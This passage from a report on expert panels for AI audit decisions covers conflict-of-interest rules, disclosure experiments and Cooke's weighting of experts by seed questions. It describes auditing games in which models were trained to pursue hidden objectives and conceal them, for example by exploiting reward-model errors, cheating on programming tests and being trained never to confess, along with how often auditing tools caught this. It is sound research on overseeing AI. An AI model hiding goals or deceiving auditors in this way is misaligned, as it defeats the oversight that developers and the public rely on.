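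Belief may distort estimates at least as much as money does. The psychotherapy studies described earlier found that researchers tend to get better results for treatments they favor, often with no financial interest involved. Balancing optimists with skeptics can also fail, because the midpoint between their estimates can be wrong.

A 1997 law requires the Academies to balance points of view on their committees and to avoid appointing people with direct conflicts of interest, unless their expertise is essential and not available elsewhere. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, reported serious breaches of both requirements. But CSPI counted any relevant financial tie from the previous five years, while the Academies' 2003 rules covered only current interests. This difference matters for audits because a researcher who left a developer last month and sold every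 share would have a clear conflict under CSPI's definition but none under the 2003 rules.

The Academies revised their conflict of interest policy in 2017 after some committee members had failed to disclose ties to industry, according to Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*. They adopted another policy in September 2021. POGO (2021), a group that monitors the government, argues that the new policy still admits people with potentially problematic relationships.

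### Invited specialists at the cancer agency

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the WHO, convenes working groups to judge whether a substance or an occupation can cause cancer. Companies pay for many of the studies, and some of the scientists who know a substance best have taken that money. Cogliano and colleagues describe a tension between using the best-qualified experts and keeping the evaluation's impartiality above question.

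IARC has a separate role, the invited specialist, for someone with critical knowledge and a conflict of interest. Invited specialists join the discussions but can't chair the meeting or a subgroup, draft text about the cancer data, or take part in the evaluation. Under the current rules (IARC, 2019), they may help write only the section on how people are exposed to the substance. IARC invites them in limited numbers and only when necessary.

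Full members have usually published research on the substance. The 2019 rules therefore require someone unconnected with a study to write or review its summary. This rule is fairly mild, because members can still summarize their own work if a colleague checks it, and they can still take part in an evaluation that relies on it. An audit panel could easily go further and bar whoever ran an auditing game from writing the account of it that the evaluators read.

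The participant list for IARC's *Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2018) shows how the agency applies these categories. The group had 21 members and two invited specialists. One specialist was an expert witness for a plaintiff in a lawsuit over talcum powder and ovarian cancer, and the other co-chaired a technical committee at an outside institute. A scientist who received less than 1% of his research support from an environmental group remained a full member. The expert witness was working against a product's maker, so the restrictions don't apply only to people on industry's side. An audit panel should apply the same rules to a paid critic of AI companies as to a paid consultant for an AI company.

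About two months before a meeting, IARC publishes the participants' names with a summary of their interests, so that outsiders can report anything missing. Participants update their declarations when the meeting opens. The declaration form covers public statements and positions as well as financial interests. Members agree not to do related consulting or use inside information until the full volume is published.

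Observers have the most restricted role. Under the rules IARC updated in March 2026, they may speak only when the chair invites them and may not sit with the experts, even at lunch. These rules would suit the employees M's developer sends to watch the workshops.

### Rules at other bodies

Several other bodies also let people with conflicts contribute knowledge while limiting their influence on the result.

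| Body | What a conflicted expert may do | What the expert may not do |
|---|---|---|
| IARC | Join discussions; help write the section on exposure | Chair, draft text on cancer data, or evaluate |
| Some medical guideline panels | Discuss the evidence | Vote on the recommendation |
| European Food Safety Authority, in one waiver | Join discussions and help draft | Serve as chair, vice-chair or rapporteur |
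| Expert meetings of the UN's food agency and the WHO | Attend parts of the meeting as a resource person | Attend the rest; some may not attend at all |
| NRC | Give judgments only if their knowledge is unique | Give judgments otherwise |

The European waiver appears in *Public health aspects of Vibrio spp. related to the consumption of seafood*, and the UN procedure in *FAO/WHO Joint Expert Meeting on Microbiological Risk Assessment (JEMRA)*.

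The NRC's rule covers employees of the companies it licenses, employees of applicants, and anyone who receives substantial support from either. Each candidate discloses any real or perceived conflict in writing, and the organizers choose the best-qualified people from those without a conflict. In an audit, the developer that wants to release the model is the equivalent of a license applicant. The advice the NRC quotes also states that people with a conflict may not let it influence their judgment, but many experts wouldn't notice the influence.

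On an audit panel using the IDEA procedure, each expert's second, private estimate is the equivalent of a vote. An expert barred from giving one can still influence the result by persuading the others. Suppose one of twelve evaluators overstates the detection probability by 0.3, which raises the panel's average by 0.025. If the organizers bar this person from estimating, but their arguments persuade each of the other eleven to raise their estimate by 0.03, the average rises by 0.03. So it also matters who presents the evidence and whether anyone answers it.

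Organizations often break their own rules on conflicts, too. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* identified 41 medical organizations that required most members of a guideline committee to be free of conflicts, and 25 of them had issued a guideline in which most members disclosed financial ties to industry. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* checked 45 Danish guidelines against other records. It found conflicts for 135 of the 254 authors, but only one guideline listed any. Organizers of an audit panel should therefore check each declaration against author lists, grant announcements and company websites.

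### How much conflicts change medical recommendations

All these rules assume that conflicts affect the result, but the evidence for that in medical guidelines is weak. A 2020 Cochrane review, cited in *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, compared guidelines with and without conflicts. Those with conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to make a favorable recommendation (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.69). If half of the guidelines without conflicts recommended a drug, about 63% of those with conflicts would do so, with a plausible range of 47% to 85%.

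The review's results are therefore consistent with a large effect or with none. Undeclared conflicts may also have hidden part of the effect, since some guidelines that looked free of conflicts probably weren't. A 2019 review found that 32% of guideline authors had financial conflicts they hadn't disclosed. An organizer can't use either review to estimate how far off a shareholder's detection probability will be, because recommending a drug is a different kind of judgment from estimating a probability.

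### When disclosure makes advice worse

Declaring an interest is supposed to warn listeners so that they can discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the fullest account. Some of the 147 students in the experiment were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more the closer their estimates came to its value. The others were advisers, who could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

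Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and in half of these groups a note under the adviser's suggestion disclosed this incentive to the estimator. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
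| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, and their errors grew. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they say, or because having given a warning makes them feel entitled to mislead. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both mechanisms in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

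The listeners' failure to discount enough resembles anchoring, in which people stay too close to a number they have just heard. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some also read that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The warnings had no significant effect. Evaluators who hear a proponent say 0.8 may have similar trouble ignoring it, even if they know the proponent owns shares.

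The coin experiment is less worrying for a panel than for one person with one adviser. A panel averages its estimates, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Disclosure raised the average estimate by only $1.33, which was not statistically significant. The students also tended to undervalue the jars, so the inflated advice happened to bring their average almost exactly to the true value.

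Cain, Loewenstein and Moore corrected for this weakness in a second experiment with 261 people. Estimators judged the sale prices of four houses near a university in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Participants had detailed information about the houses, each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly this time, but the advice was still more biased than without disclosure.

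Later experiments don't all agree. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers thought clients should come first, and increased it where they thought self-interest was normal. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. They think disclosed conflicts are still dangerous when the bias is unintentional, as it probably is for most interpretability researchers.

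Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The burden of disclosure*, found in six experiments that people may trust advice less after a disclosure but feel more pressure to follow it, because they don't want to go against the adviser's interest. Panelists who know one another could easily feel this pressure. Collecting estimates privately should reduce it, and having the organizers announce the interests might too. An IARC code of conduct requires experts to declare their interests aloud to the group unless the chair or secretariat does it for them. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, also recommends involving a third party.

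Disclosing a conflict of interest can also hurt an honest expert. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments with 1,766 people in which advisers gave good advice but still had to declare a conflict. It describes a "disclosure penalty" to the relationship between adviser and listener. An audit panel could similarly dismiss a developer's employee who was right about a tool, so evaluators should check the employee's facts even if they distrust the employee's conclusion.

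### Interests that experts can give up

Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) showed advisers a grid of 900 dots and told them how many were filled in. The people they advised saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 if their estimate was within ten of the right number. In the first experiment, advisers could not avoid the conflict, and they earned more if the estimate was too high. Their advice was too high by an average of 29 dots without disclosure and 92 with it, much as in the coin experiment.

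In the second experiment, advisers could choose between this kind of payment and one that rewarded accuracy. When nobody would find out, 63% accepted the conflict, compared with 33% when they would have to disclose it. The average error in the advice fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of people who estimated correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Most advisers who turned down the conflict gave ethical reasons.

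A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, had a similar result. Mandatory disclosure reduced the share who accepted the conflict from 39% to 16%. When disclosure was optional, 24% accepted it, and every adviser who refused it chose to disclose that. But the few who accepted the conflict and had to disclose it gave advice just as inflated as that of advisers who could hide it.

An interpretability researcher can decline a consulting contract, sell shares or wait until after the panel to join a startup, but can't give up ten years of work on a method. Organizers should therefore publish their rules and the declaration form before they invite anyone, so that candidates have time to drop the interests they can. For interests that candidates can't drop, a restricted role is safer than disclosure alone.

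### A specimen declaration

This declaration is from an invented researcher whom the organizers want as an evaluator for the question about model M:

> The researcher has worked at a university since June 2025, after three years at developer B, which competes with M's developer. They hold options in developer B worth about $300,000, and their spouse holds only index funds. They have no startup holdings now, but sold a small stake in an interpretability startup in 2024. A philanthropy has given them $200,000 for research on probes, ending in 2027. Developer B provides about 5% of their department's research money, but none for their group. They have used four of the six tools on the list and invented none, and they wrote a paper in 2024 with the inventor of one. In a 2025 interview, they said that audits would catch most hidden goals by 2028. When they left developer B, they agreed not to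 criticize it in public. They have no such agreement with M's developer or with the maker of any tool on the list.

The next table gives possible consequences for each item. An expert in a restricted role can be a proponent or a resource expert, but can't chair, write the question, draft the summary of evidence or give an estimate. An excluded expert has no role.

| Item | Disclosure only | Restricted role | Exclusion |
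|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Past job at an AI developer | Current job at M's developer, a competitor or a firm that assesses M's developer from inside | Takes part in deciding whether to release M |
| Shares and options | Index funds, or up to $10,000 in any one developer | More than $10,000 in M's developer or a competitor | Won't agree to stop trading until the result is public |
| Startup holdings | Stake sold in the past five years | Current stake in a company whose tool is on the list, or in its rival | The company's contract depends on the panel's result |
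| Grants | Any grant for interpretability, control or behavioral testing | M's developer or a competitor funds the expert's own group | Payment depends on the estimate |
| Audited tools | Has used a tool, or written a paper with its inventor | Invented or maintains a tool on the list, or its direct rival | Won't tell the panel about known failures |
| Public forecasts | Any public statement on how well audits work | Campaigns for or against the release of M | Says that no evidence could change the forecast |
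| Limits on criticism | Agreement covering a company with no part in the audit | Agreement covering M's developer or the maker of a listed tool | An employer can approve or edit the expert's answers |

The hypothetical researcher's options in developer B would restrict their role. Every other item on the form requires only disclosure, so the researcher could serve as an evaluator if they sold the options before the panel starts. The organizers would still consider the researcher's public forecast when balancing optimists and skeptics.

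The thresholds are matters of judgment. A 1% move in the share price would change the value of a $10,000 holding by $100, which is probably much less than the panel would pay an expert for weeks of work. A stricter organizer could set the limit at zero.

The last item is unusual on such forms, but it's important for a panel that relies on written reasons. An expert who has promised not to criticize M's developer can fully explain a high estimate but only partly explain a low one, so the other evaluators would hear mostly the favorable things the expert knows. Some of these agreements may be confidential, so the form should let a candidate answer "cannot say". The organizers should treat that answer as a reason for a restricted role.

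### Would strict rules leave enough competent people?

Anyone who applies these rules to a small field may run out of evaluators. The IAP warns that the most competent people often hold positions that look like conflicts of interest. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, complains that IARC gives only observer status to experts who work outside universities and research institutes. The council has an obvious interest in the matter, but its objection would be serious for interpretability, where many leading researchers work for companies.

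The *Open Problems* review, used earlier as an example pool of panelists, has 29 authors. For an audit of an OpenAI model, the employer rule would restrict 13 of them, leaving 16. If one in five of those accepted, as in the two AI risk studies described earlier, the organizers would get about three evaluators, but the illustrative panel needs six interpretability researchers and auditors.

Without restrictions, the same list would produce about six specialists. The rules therefore reduce the number of specialists on the panel by roughly half, while refusals reduce it by four-fifths. Organizers who are short of people may gain more by paying better and searching more widely than by accepting shareholders. The 13 restricted authors could still explain how their tools work and where they fail.

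A smaller panel can be more accurate if its members are less biased. Six insiders with a bias of 0.10 and a spread of 0.10, as assumed earlier, have a typical error of 0.108. Three insiders with the same spread would have a smaller error if their shared bias were below about 0.09. If three people without financial interests knew less about the newest models, and so had a spread of 0.15, their shared bias would have to be below about 0.065.

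Exclusion may reduce the bias that much if most of it comes from shares and salaries, and strict rules would then clearly be worth having. But if most of it comes from sincere enthusiasm for the field, the remaining three will be nearly as optimistic as the original six, and the panel will have lost knowledge for little benefit. Nobody has measured how much each source contributes among interpretability researchers. Li estimates that excluding closely linked reviewers would make medical research funding slightly worse. This is a reason for caution about rules based on professional closeness, but it doesn't apply well to people with millions of dollars in shares.

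Exceptions are a reasonable compromise if they are rare and public. The National Academies allow a member with a conflict when they can't find a suitable person without one. They disclose the conflict when the committee forms, post it on their website and record it in the report. An organizer who needs such exceptions should first consider people whose group has a modest grant from a competitor, and should consider anyone who would gain directly from the release of M last, if at all.

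## Testing experts on questions with known answers

Organizers can test how well experts estimate probabilities by asking them seed questions, whose answers the organizers already know or will soon know. They can then give more weight to the experts who do well. The best-known procedure for this is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Risk analysts have used it to assess risks from nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets. Researchers have now run enough auditing experiments to supply seed questions for a panel on interpretability audits, although nearly all of these experiments use planted flaws.

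### How the classical model scores an expert

For each seed question, the expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. For example, an expert asked what percentage of a certain kind of audit succeeds might answer 20, 50 and 80. This gives the true answer a 5% chance of being below 20, a 45% chance of being between 20 and 50, a 45% chance of being between 50 and 80, and a 5% chance of being above 80. If the expert is perfectly calibrated, the true answers to 20 questions should split 1, 9, 9 and 1 across the four intervals.

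The calibration score depends on how far the actual split is from this ideal. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the formulas. If *s* is the share of true answers in an interval, *p* is the share that should be there and *M* is the number of questions, the discrepancy is

2*M* × the sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the four intervals.

The discrepancy is zero when the split is perfect. The calibration score is the p-value of the discrepancy, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have one at least this large by chance. A score of 0.5 is unremarkable, but an expert who scores 0.001 was either very unlucky or badly calibrated. Analysts calculate the p-value from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only a rough approximation when there are ten questions.

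An expert can get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges. Someone whose ranges contain all ten true answers, with five above their middle values and five below, still scores 0.55. The information score therefore rewards narrow ranges. It is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*r*) over the intervals, averaged over the questions, where *p* is the probability assigned to an interval and *r* is the interval's width as a share of the whole scale (here 0 to 100). An expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 scores zero, because those are the answers of someone who considers every percentage equally likely.

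An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, and anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff gets no weight. The analyst scores the panel's combined answers as if they came from one more expert, and picks the cutoff that makes this score highest.

Calibration scores usually determine the experts' weights because they vary much more than information scores. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, analyzed 33 studies in which the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. The information scores of 322 experts in earlier studies were all between 0.25 and 3.81.

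The question about model M needs a small change before an audit panel can use this method. It asks for the probability of a single event, and it is unclear what the 5th percentile of such a probability would mean. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) recommends asking for a relative frequency where possible. Organizers could ask how many of 100 audits of models like M would succeed. Experts in the IDEA procedure already give a low value, a high value and a best guess, so the organizers would only have to set the confidence level for the range at 90% and define the best guess as the median.

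### Ten questions and two experts

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions about how often audits succeed. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume Expert A's ranges are always as informative as the answer 20, 50 and 80, and Expert B's are always as informative as 40, 50 and 60.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Discrepancy | 0.89 | 15.0 |
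| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Calibration × information | 0.19 | 0.0021 |
| Share of the weight | 98.9% | 1.1% |

Expert A's calibration score of 0.83 is the highest possible with ten questions, because a perfect score would require half an answer to fall in each outer interval. Expert B's narrow ranges give an information score five times as high, but six of the ten true answers fall outside them, so B's calibration score is about 460 times lower than A's. With the common cutoff of 0.05, B gets no weight.

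If A's average estimate for model M is 0.4 and B's is 0.8, equal weights give a detection probability of 0.6. With the 10% prior from earlier sections, the undetected risk is then 4%. The classical model gives a detection probability of 0.40 and an undetected risk of 6%. A developer with a 5% limit would release the model under equal weights but not under the classical model.

The calibration score can also expose an expert whose estimates are consistently too high or too low. An optimist whose ranges contain all ten true answers, but always in the lower half, scores only 0.001. This is useful when the organizers suspect that a stake has pushed estimates up. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (2024) finds that an alternative accuracy test doesn't detect this kind of bias, so an audit panel should probably prefer Cooke's calibration score. But ten questions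 can't reveal mild optimism. An expert with two true answers below the range, five in its lower half and three in its upper half scores a respectable 0.24.

Small differences in the score can be accidental. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same ranges and differed only in four middle values. The expert who got those four exactly right scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because the method counts an exact match as falling in the lower half. Hanea and Nane advise against giving much importance to differences between scores above 0.05. But the weights still depend on those differences, so the expert who scored 0.83 would get roughly twice the weight of the other.

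More seed questions would help. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten, and Hanea and Nane suggest at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied the weights to a panel of language models answering exam questions. Using fifty seed questions per subject instead of five raised the panel's accuracy modestly, from 85.85% to 87.42%.

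### Do the weights improve on a simple average?

Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, but only when the analysts tested both on the seed questions used to set the weights. A fairer test is to set the weights using some questions and compare the two methods on others.

*Comment on Cooke's classical method* (Clemen 2008) left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the performance weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. *Response to discussants* (Cooke 2008) instead split the questions in each of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of these 26 comparisons.

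Cooke argues that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose a coin has come up heads exactly half the time, and one expert puts the chance of heads at 0.8 while another puts it at 0.2. They deserve equal weight, and their average is a correct 0.5. If the analyst leaves out one toss that came up tails, the remaining tosses contain an extra head, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast for the omitted toss then gives tails a probability of only 0.32. Leaving out a head has the opposite effect, so the expert whose forecast was worse for the omitted toss always gets more weight.

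This is a good reason to hold out several questions at once. Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20%, for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

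Performance-based weights did better overall than equal weights because they produced narrower ranges. Their average calibration score on the held-out questions was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. In Colson and Cooke's studies, they roughly doubled the information score, which corresponds to halving the width of the range. A panel's range for the detection probability might shrink from 0.2–0.8 to 0.35–0.65, which would lower the undetected risk at the low end from 8% to 6.5%. If a release depends on the low end, a wrongly narrow range does more harm than one that is too wide.

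Weighting experts by performance improves the best guess less than it improves the range. Averaging the experts' middle values produced a typical error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted combination and 1.46 times that of an equal-weight combination of their full distributions. So most of the improvement came from asking for ranges and pooling the full distributions, and the performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%.

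Some experts are better at these questions than others. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the differences between experts were just luck, a real panel's scores should resemble those of its shuffled versions. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration was in the top 5% of the shuffled results, compared with the two or three studies expected by chance.

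*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that these tests may automatically favor Cooke's method, because they judge the weights by calibration times information, the same formula that sets them. Cooke also has a stake in the outcome, since he invented the method and co-wrote the two largest recent reviews. However, the data are public, and Eggstaff and two colleagues, working without Cooke, found that performance weights did better in 45 of 62 studies.

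People also disagree about what makes a good forecaster. Cooke's 2008 reply compares two people who each forecast rain for 1,000 days. The first person's probabilities all match how often it rains, so it rains on 35% of the days given a 35% chance. With the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above 50%. Cooke calls the second forecaster wildly inaccurate and faults the quadratic score, which works like the Brier score, for ranking this forecaster higher. But the second forecaster is more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. An interpretability specialist could similarly rank audits perfectly while giving numbers that are all too high. The classical model would give this specialist almost no weight, but the organizers would do better to keep the ranking and correct the numbers.

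### The 2025 auditing game

Seed questions for an audit panel require audits with known results. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early one, run by Samuel Marks and colleagues. It involved reward models, which are AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 errors that a reward model might make, such as overrating any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught a Claude model that reward models make all 52 errors, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It then exploited the other five too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it never to admit this aim.

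Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. After the teams had investigated freely, the organizers told them one of the 52 behaviors and asked them to identify its cause and list other behaviors with the same cause. The three teams with access to the training data answered correctly, and finding the few documents about reward-model errors led them to the answer. The fourth team, which had no access to the data, failed.

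A single researcher on the best-performing team used sparse autoencoders to find the crucial documents in 90 minutes. Anthropic later discovered that an ordinary search of the training data for text about misbehaving AI worked equally well. Sparse autoencoders did help in a case where search failed. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, a search based on the recipe returned only more recipes, but the active autoencoder features included some about reward-model errors.

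If this game were used as a seed question, the answer would be 75%, because three of the four teams found the model's goal. With only four teams and one model, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%, so the organizers would have little reason to mark down an expert who had said 40%. The game is even less informative about the audit of model M, because M's auditors don't see the training data. Only one team in the game worked without that data, and it did not find the goal.

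### AuditBench as a source of questions

*AuditBench* provides far more results. Its 56 models are versions of one language model, with each of 14 hidden behaviors trained in four ways. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens (pieces of words) per audit and ended with ten guesses about the hidden behavior. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

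The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat with the model. The three best tools were "scaffolded" black-box tools, in which another AI writes many varied prompts for the agent. The success rate was 58.0% with a tool that has the model continue plain text, 53.2% with one that has it write the user's side of a conversation, and 51.6% with one that supplies the first words of the model's reply. Without the second AI, the same tools were no better than chatting.

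Whether the five interpretability tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| How the model learned the behavior | How it learned to hide it | Effect of interpretability tools on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behavior | Copying answers that reveal nothing | Up 6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Copying answers that reveal nothing | Changed by less than 1 point |
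| Documents describing the behavior | Also penalized for confessing | Down 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Also penalized for confessing | Down 3.8 points |

Some effects on individual models were much larger than the averages. One model in the first row is skeptical of AI regulation. The agent detected this in 1 of 16 audits by chatting, 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Two of the scaffolded tools did slightly better, at 15 of 16 each. No interpretability tool helped the agent audit a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

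Good evidence didn't always lead the agent to the right answer. In two-thirds of the audits that offered the plain-text tool, the agent never used it. When it audited another model, sparse autoencoders revealed features about competitive programming, but the agent didn't work out that the model was cheating on programming tests. An expert who predicts these results therefore has to judge the auditor as well as the tool, just as the panel has to judge the four people who will audit M.

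These are all measured frequencies, which suits the classical model. Grouping the models by training method gives 52 combinations of method and tool set, each with 224 audits. But the answers are related, because an expert who overrates Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor will probably give answers that are too high for most of them. The calibration score is calculated as if the questions were independent. If ten related questions carry only as much information as five independent ones, Expert B's score rises from 0.0018 to 0.06 and passes the cutoff. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction. Organizers should also take questions from several experiments.

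### Three sample seed questions

For each of these questions, the expert gives the values that the true percentage has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

> **1. A published result.** Researchers trained 14 models on documents describing a hidden behavior, then on example answers that don't reveal it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each of five interpretability tools, and could also chat with the model. It made ten guesses per audit. In what percentage of the 1,120 audits was at least one guess correct?

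> **2. A new run of a published experiment.** The organizers will repeat the *AuditBench* experiment on the 14 models that learned their behavior from example conversations and were penalized for confessing. The agent will be based on a newer model, named on the attached sheet, and will have sparse autoencoders and an activation oracle at the same time. In what percentage of the 224 audits will at least one of the agent's ten guesses be correct?

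> **3.** In March 2027, an outside team will train 20 models with a reward that contains mistakes, without choosing what bad habit each will develop. A separate group with full training records will then establish which bad habits, if any, each model has. Two auditors without those records will spend three days on each model, using the tools on the attached list. What percentage of the models with a bad habit will the auditors diagnose correctly?

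The answer to the first question is 46.9%. Chatting alone gave 40.2% on the same models. Organizers who use published figures should record which version they used. For example, an online summary of *AuditBench* gives about 37% for the chat-only agent overall, while the paper gives 35.5%.

The other two experiments are hypothetical. The second would be fairly easy to run because the researchers released the models, the agent and the evaluation code. The third would take 120 working days of auditing to produce a single answer, but it is closest to what the panel has to judge. Hanea and Nane think the best seed questions are predictions about the same subject as the main question, and they treat known results from a neighboring subject as a last resort.

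### Leaked answers and authors on the panel

A specialist who has read *AuditBench* may remember that the answer to the first question is 46.9%. If Expert B had already read four of the six answers that fell outside B's ranges, B's calibration score could rise from 0.0018 to 0.83. B would then seem to be an excellent judge of uncertainty but would be just as overconfident about model M as before.

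Leakage tends to favor the people with the most at stake, since they read the most papers on audits and know the most people who write them. This makes seed questions less useful for testing whether insiders are better, which is one of the main reasons to use them. Organizers can ask experts to skip any question whose answer they have seen. The standard software for the classical model can handle skipped questions by adjusting everyone's calibration score to the smallest number of questions that any expert answered. But experts may not admit to having seen an answer, or may half remember it without realizing.

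Authors can't sensibly be tested on their own results. *AuditBench* has 11 authors, including Marks, so a panel that used both experiments could not test Marks on either. Hanea and colleagues recommend consulting specialists when writing seed questions, but those specialists then can't be on the panel. The obvious solution is to have people who published auditing experiments help write the questions, perhaps while serving as resource experts, and to choose evaluators from other people. In a small field, this excludes some of the best candidates from the panel.

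Whoever chooses the questions can also influence the experts' weights. The agent succeeded in 86.6% of audits when it used the best tool on the easiest type of model, but averaged 22.2% across tools on the hardest type. Optimists would therefore score better on a test of easy cases, and skeptics on a test of hard ones. Organizers can avoid this by drawing combinations of tool and model type at random from the full table of results.

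Unpublished experiments are the best protection against leakage. According to Cooke and colleagues, thinking about an experiment that nobody can run often leads organizers to similar ones that someone has run but not published. AI developers probably have many such results, including failures they had little reason to publish, but their employees may know them. New runs like the one in the second sample question avoid this problem as long as the people who run them have no contact with the panel. Nobody can know the results of forthcoming experiments in advance, but the panel has to wait for those results to calculate the weights.

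### Does skill on planted flaws carry over?

The panel has to judge audits of models with unintended goals, and someone who predicts auditing games well may be poor at this. *AuditBench* warns that training a behavior into a model on purpose changes only a small, readable part of its internals, so its models may be easier to audit than ones whose problems emerged by accident. Even among models with planted flaws, interpretability tools that helped audits of models trained one way hindered audits of models trained another way.

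The classical model requires only that experts who know the limits of their knowledge in one case also know them in the other, so success rates don't have to carry over. A good evaluator could give narrow ranges for *AuditBench* results and a much wider one for model M.

There is little evidence on whether experts' skill carries over from questions about planted flaws to questions about accidental ones. The shuffling test by Cooke and colleagues showed lasting differences in skill, but only across questions from a single field. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that good performance on one kind of task carries over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. Those two tasks differ more than judging planted flaws and judging accidental ones, so the studies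 don't settle whether skill carries over between the two kinds of flaw.

The information score makes the problem worse. Someone who has spent two years running auditing games can give narrow and accurate ranges for planted flaws, so the classical model will give them a large weight. If they also give a narrow range for model M out of habit, the panel's range will be too narrow as well. A safer method is to give no weight to experts whose calibration is clearly poor and equal weight to everyone else. This loses most of the advantage Colson and Cooke found, but that advantage was mainly narrower ranges, which are hard to trust when the question is so far from the evidence.

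Organizers can partly test whether the skill carries over. They could rank the experts once by their scores on planted flaws and once by their scores on experiments like the one in the third sample question, where the flaws are side effects of training. If the two rankings were similar, organizers would have more reason to trust them for accidental goals too. With twelve experts, though, the rank correlation would have to be about 0.6 to be statistically significant, and few panels could run enough of these experiments to measure it well. Neither ranking would show how well experts judge audits of a model that deliberately hides its goal for months, because nobody has a confirmed example to ask about.

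Seed questions also don't test for deliberate exaggeration. A shareholder has no reason to distort an answer about an *AuditBench* experiment, since no release depends on it and the organizers will check it. The same person can answer every seed question honestly, gain weight as a result, and then exaggerate about model M. The most commonly used weighting method gave one expert all the weight in 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies. In a more recent study of ice sheets with 20 experts, seven experts' weights varied between zero and 100% depending on which 13 of the 16 seed questions the analysts used. If an evaluator exaggerates by 0.3, the panel's detection probability rises by only 0.025 when all twelve members have equal weight, but by 0.18 when the evaluator has 60% of the weight, which understates the undetected risk by 1.8 percentage points. Capping each person's weight at 20% would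 limit the rise to 0.06.

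## Adjusting for interests and reporting the result

Suppose the interpretability researchers on a panel give an average detection probability of 0.70 and the generalists give 0.45. The researchers may know something the generalists don't, or they may want audits to work, or both. Any of these could produce the 0.25 gap, so the organizers can't determine from the gap alone whether to trust the higher estimate or correct it. Economists call this an identification problem.

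### Why a gap doesn't prove bias

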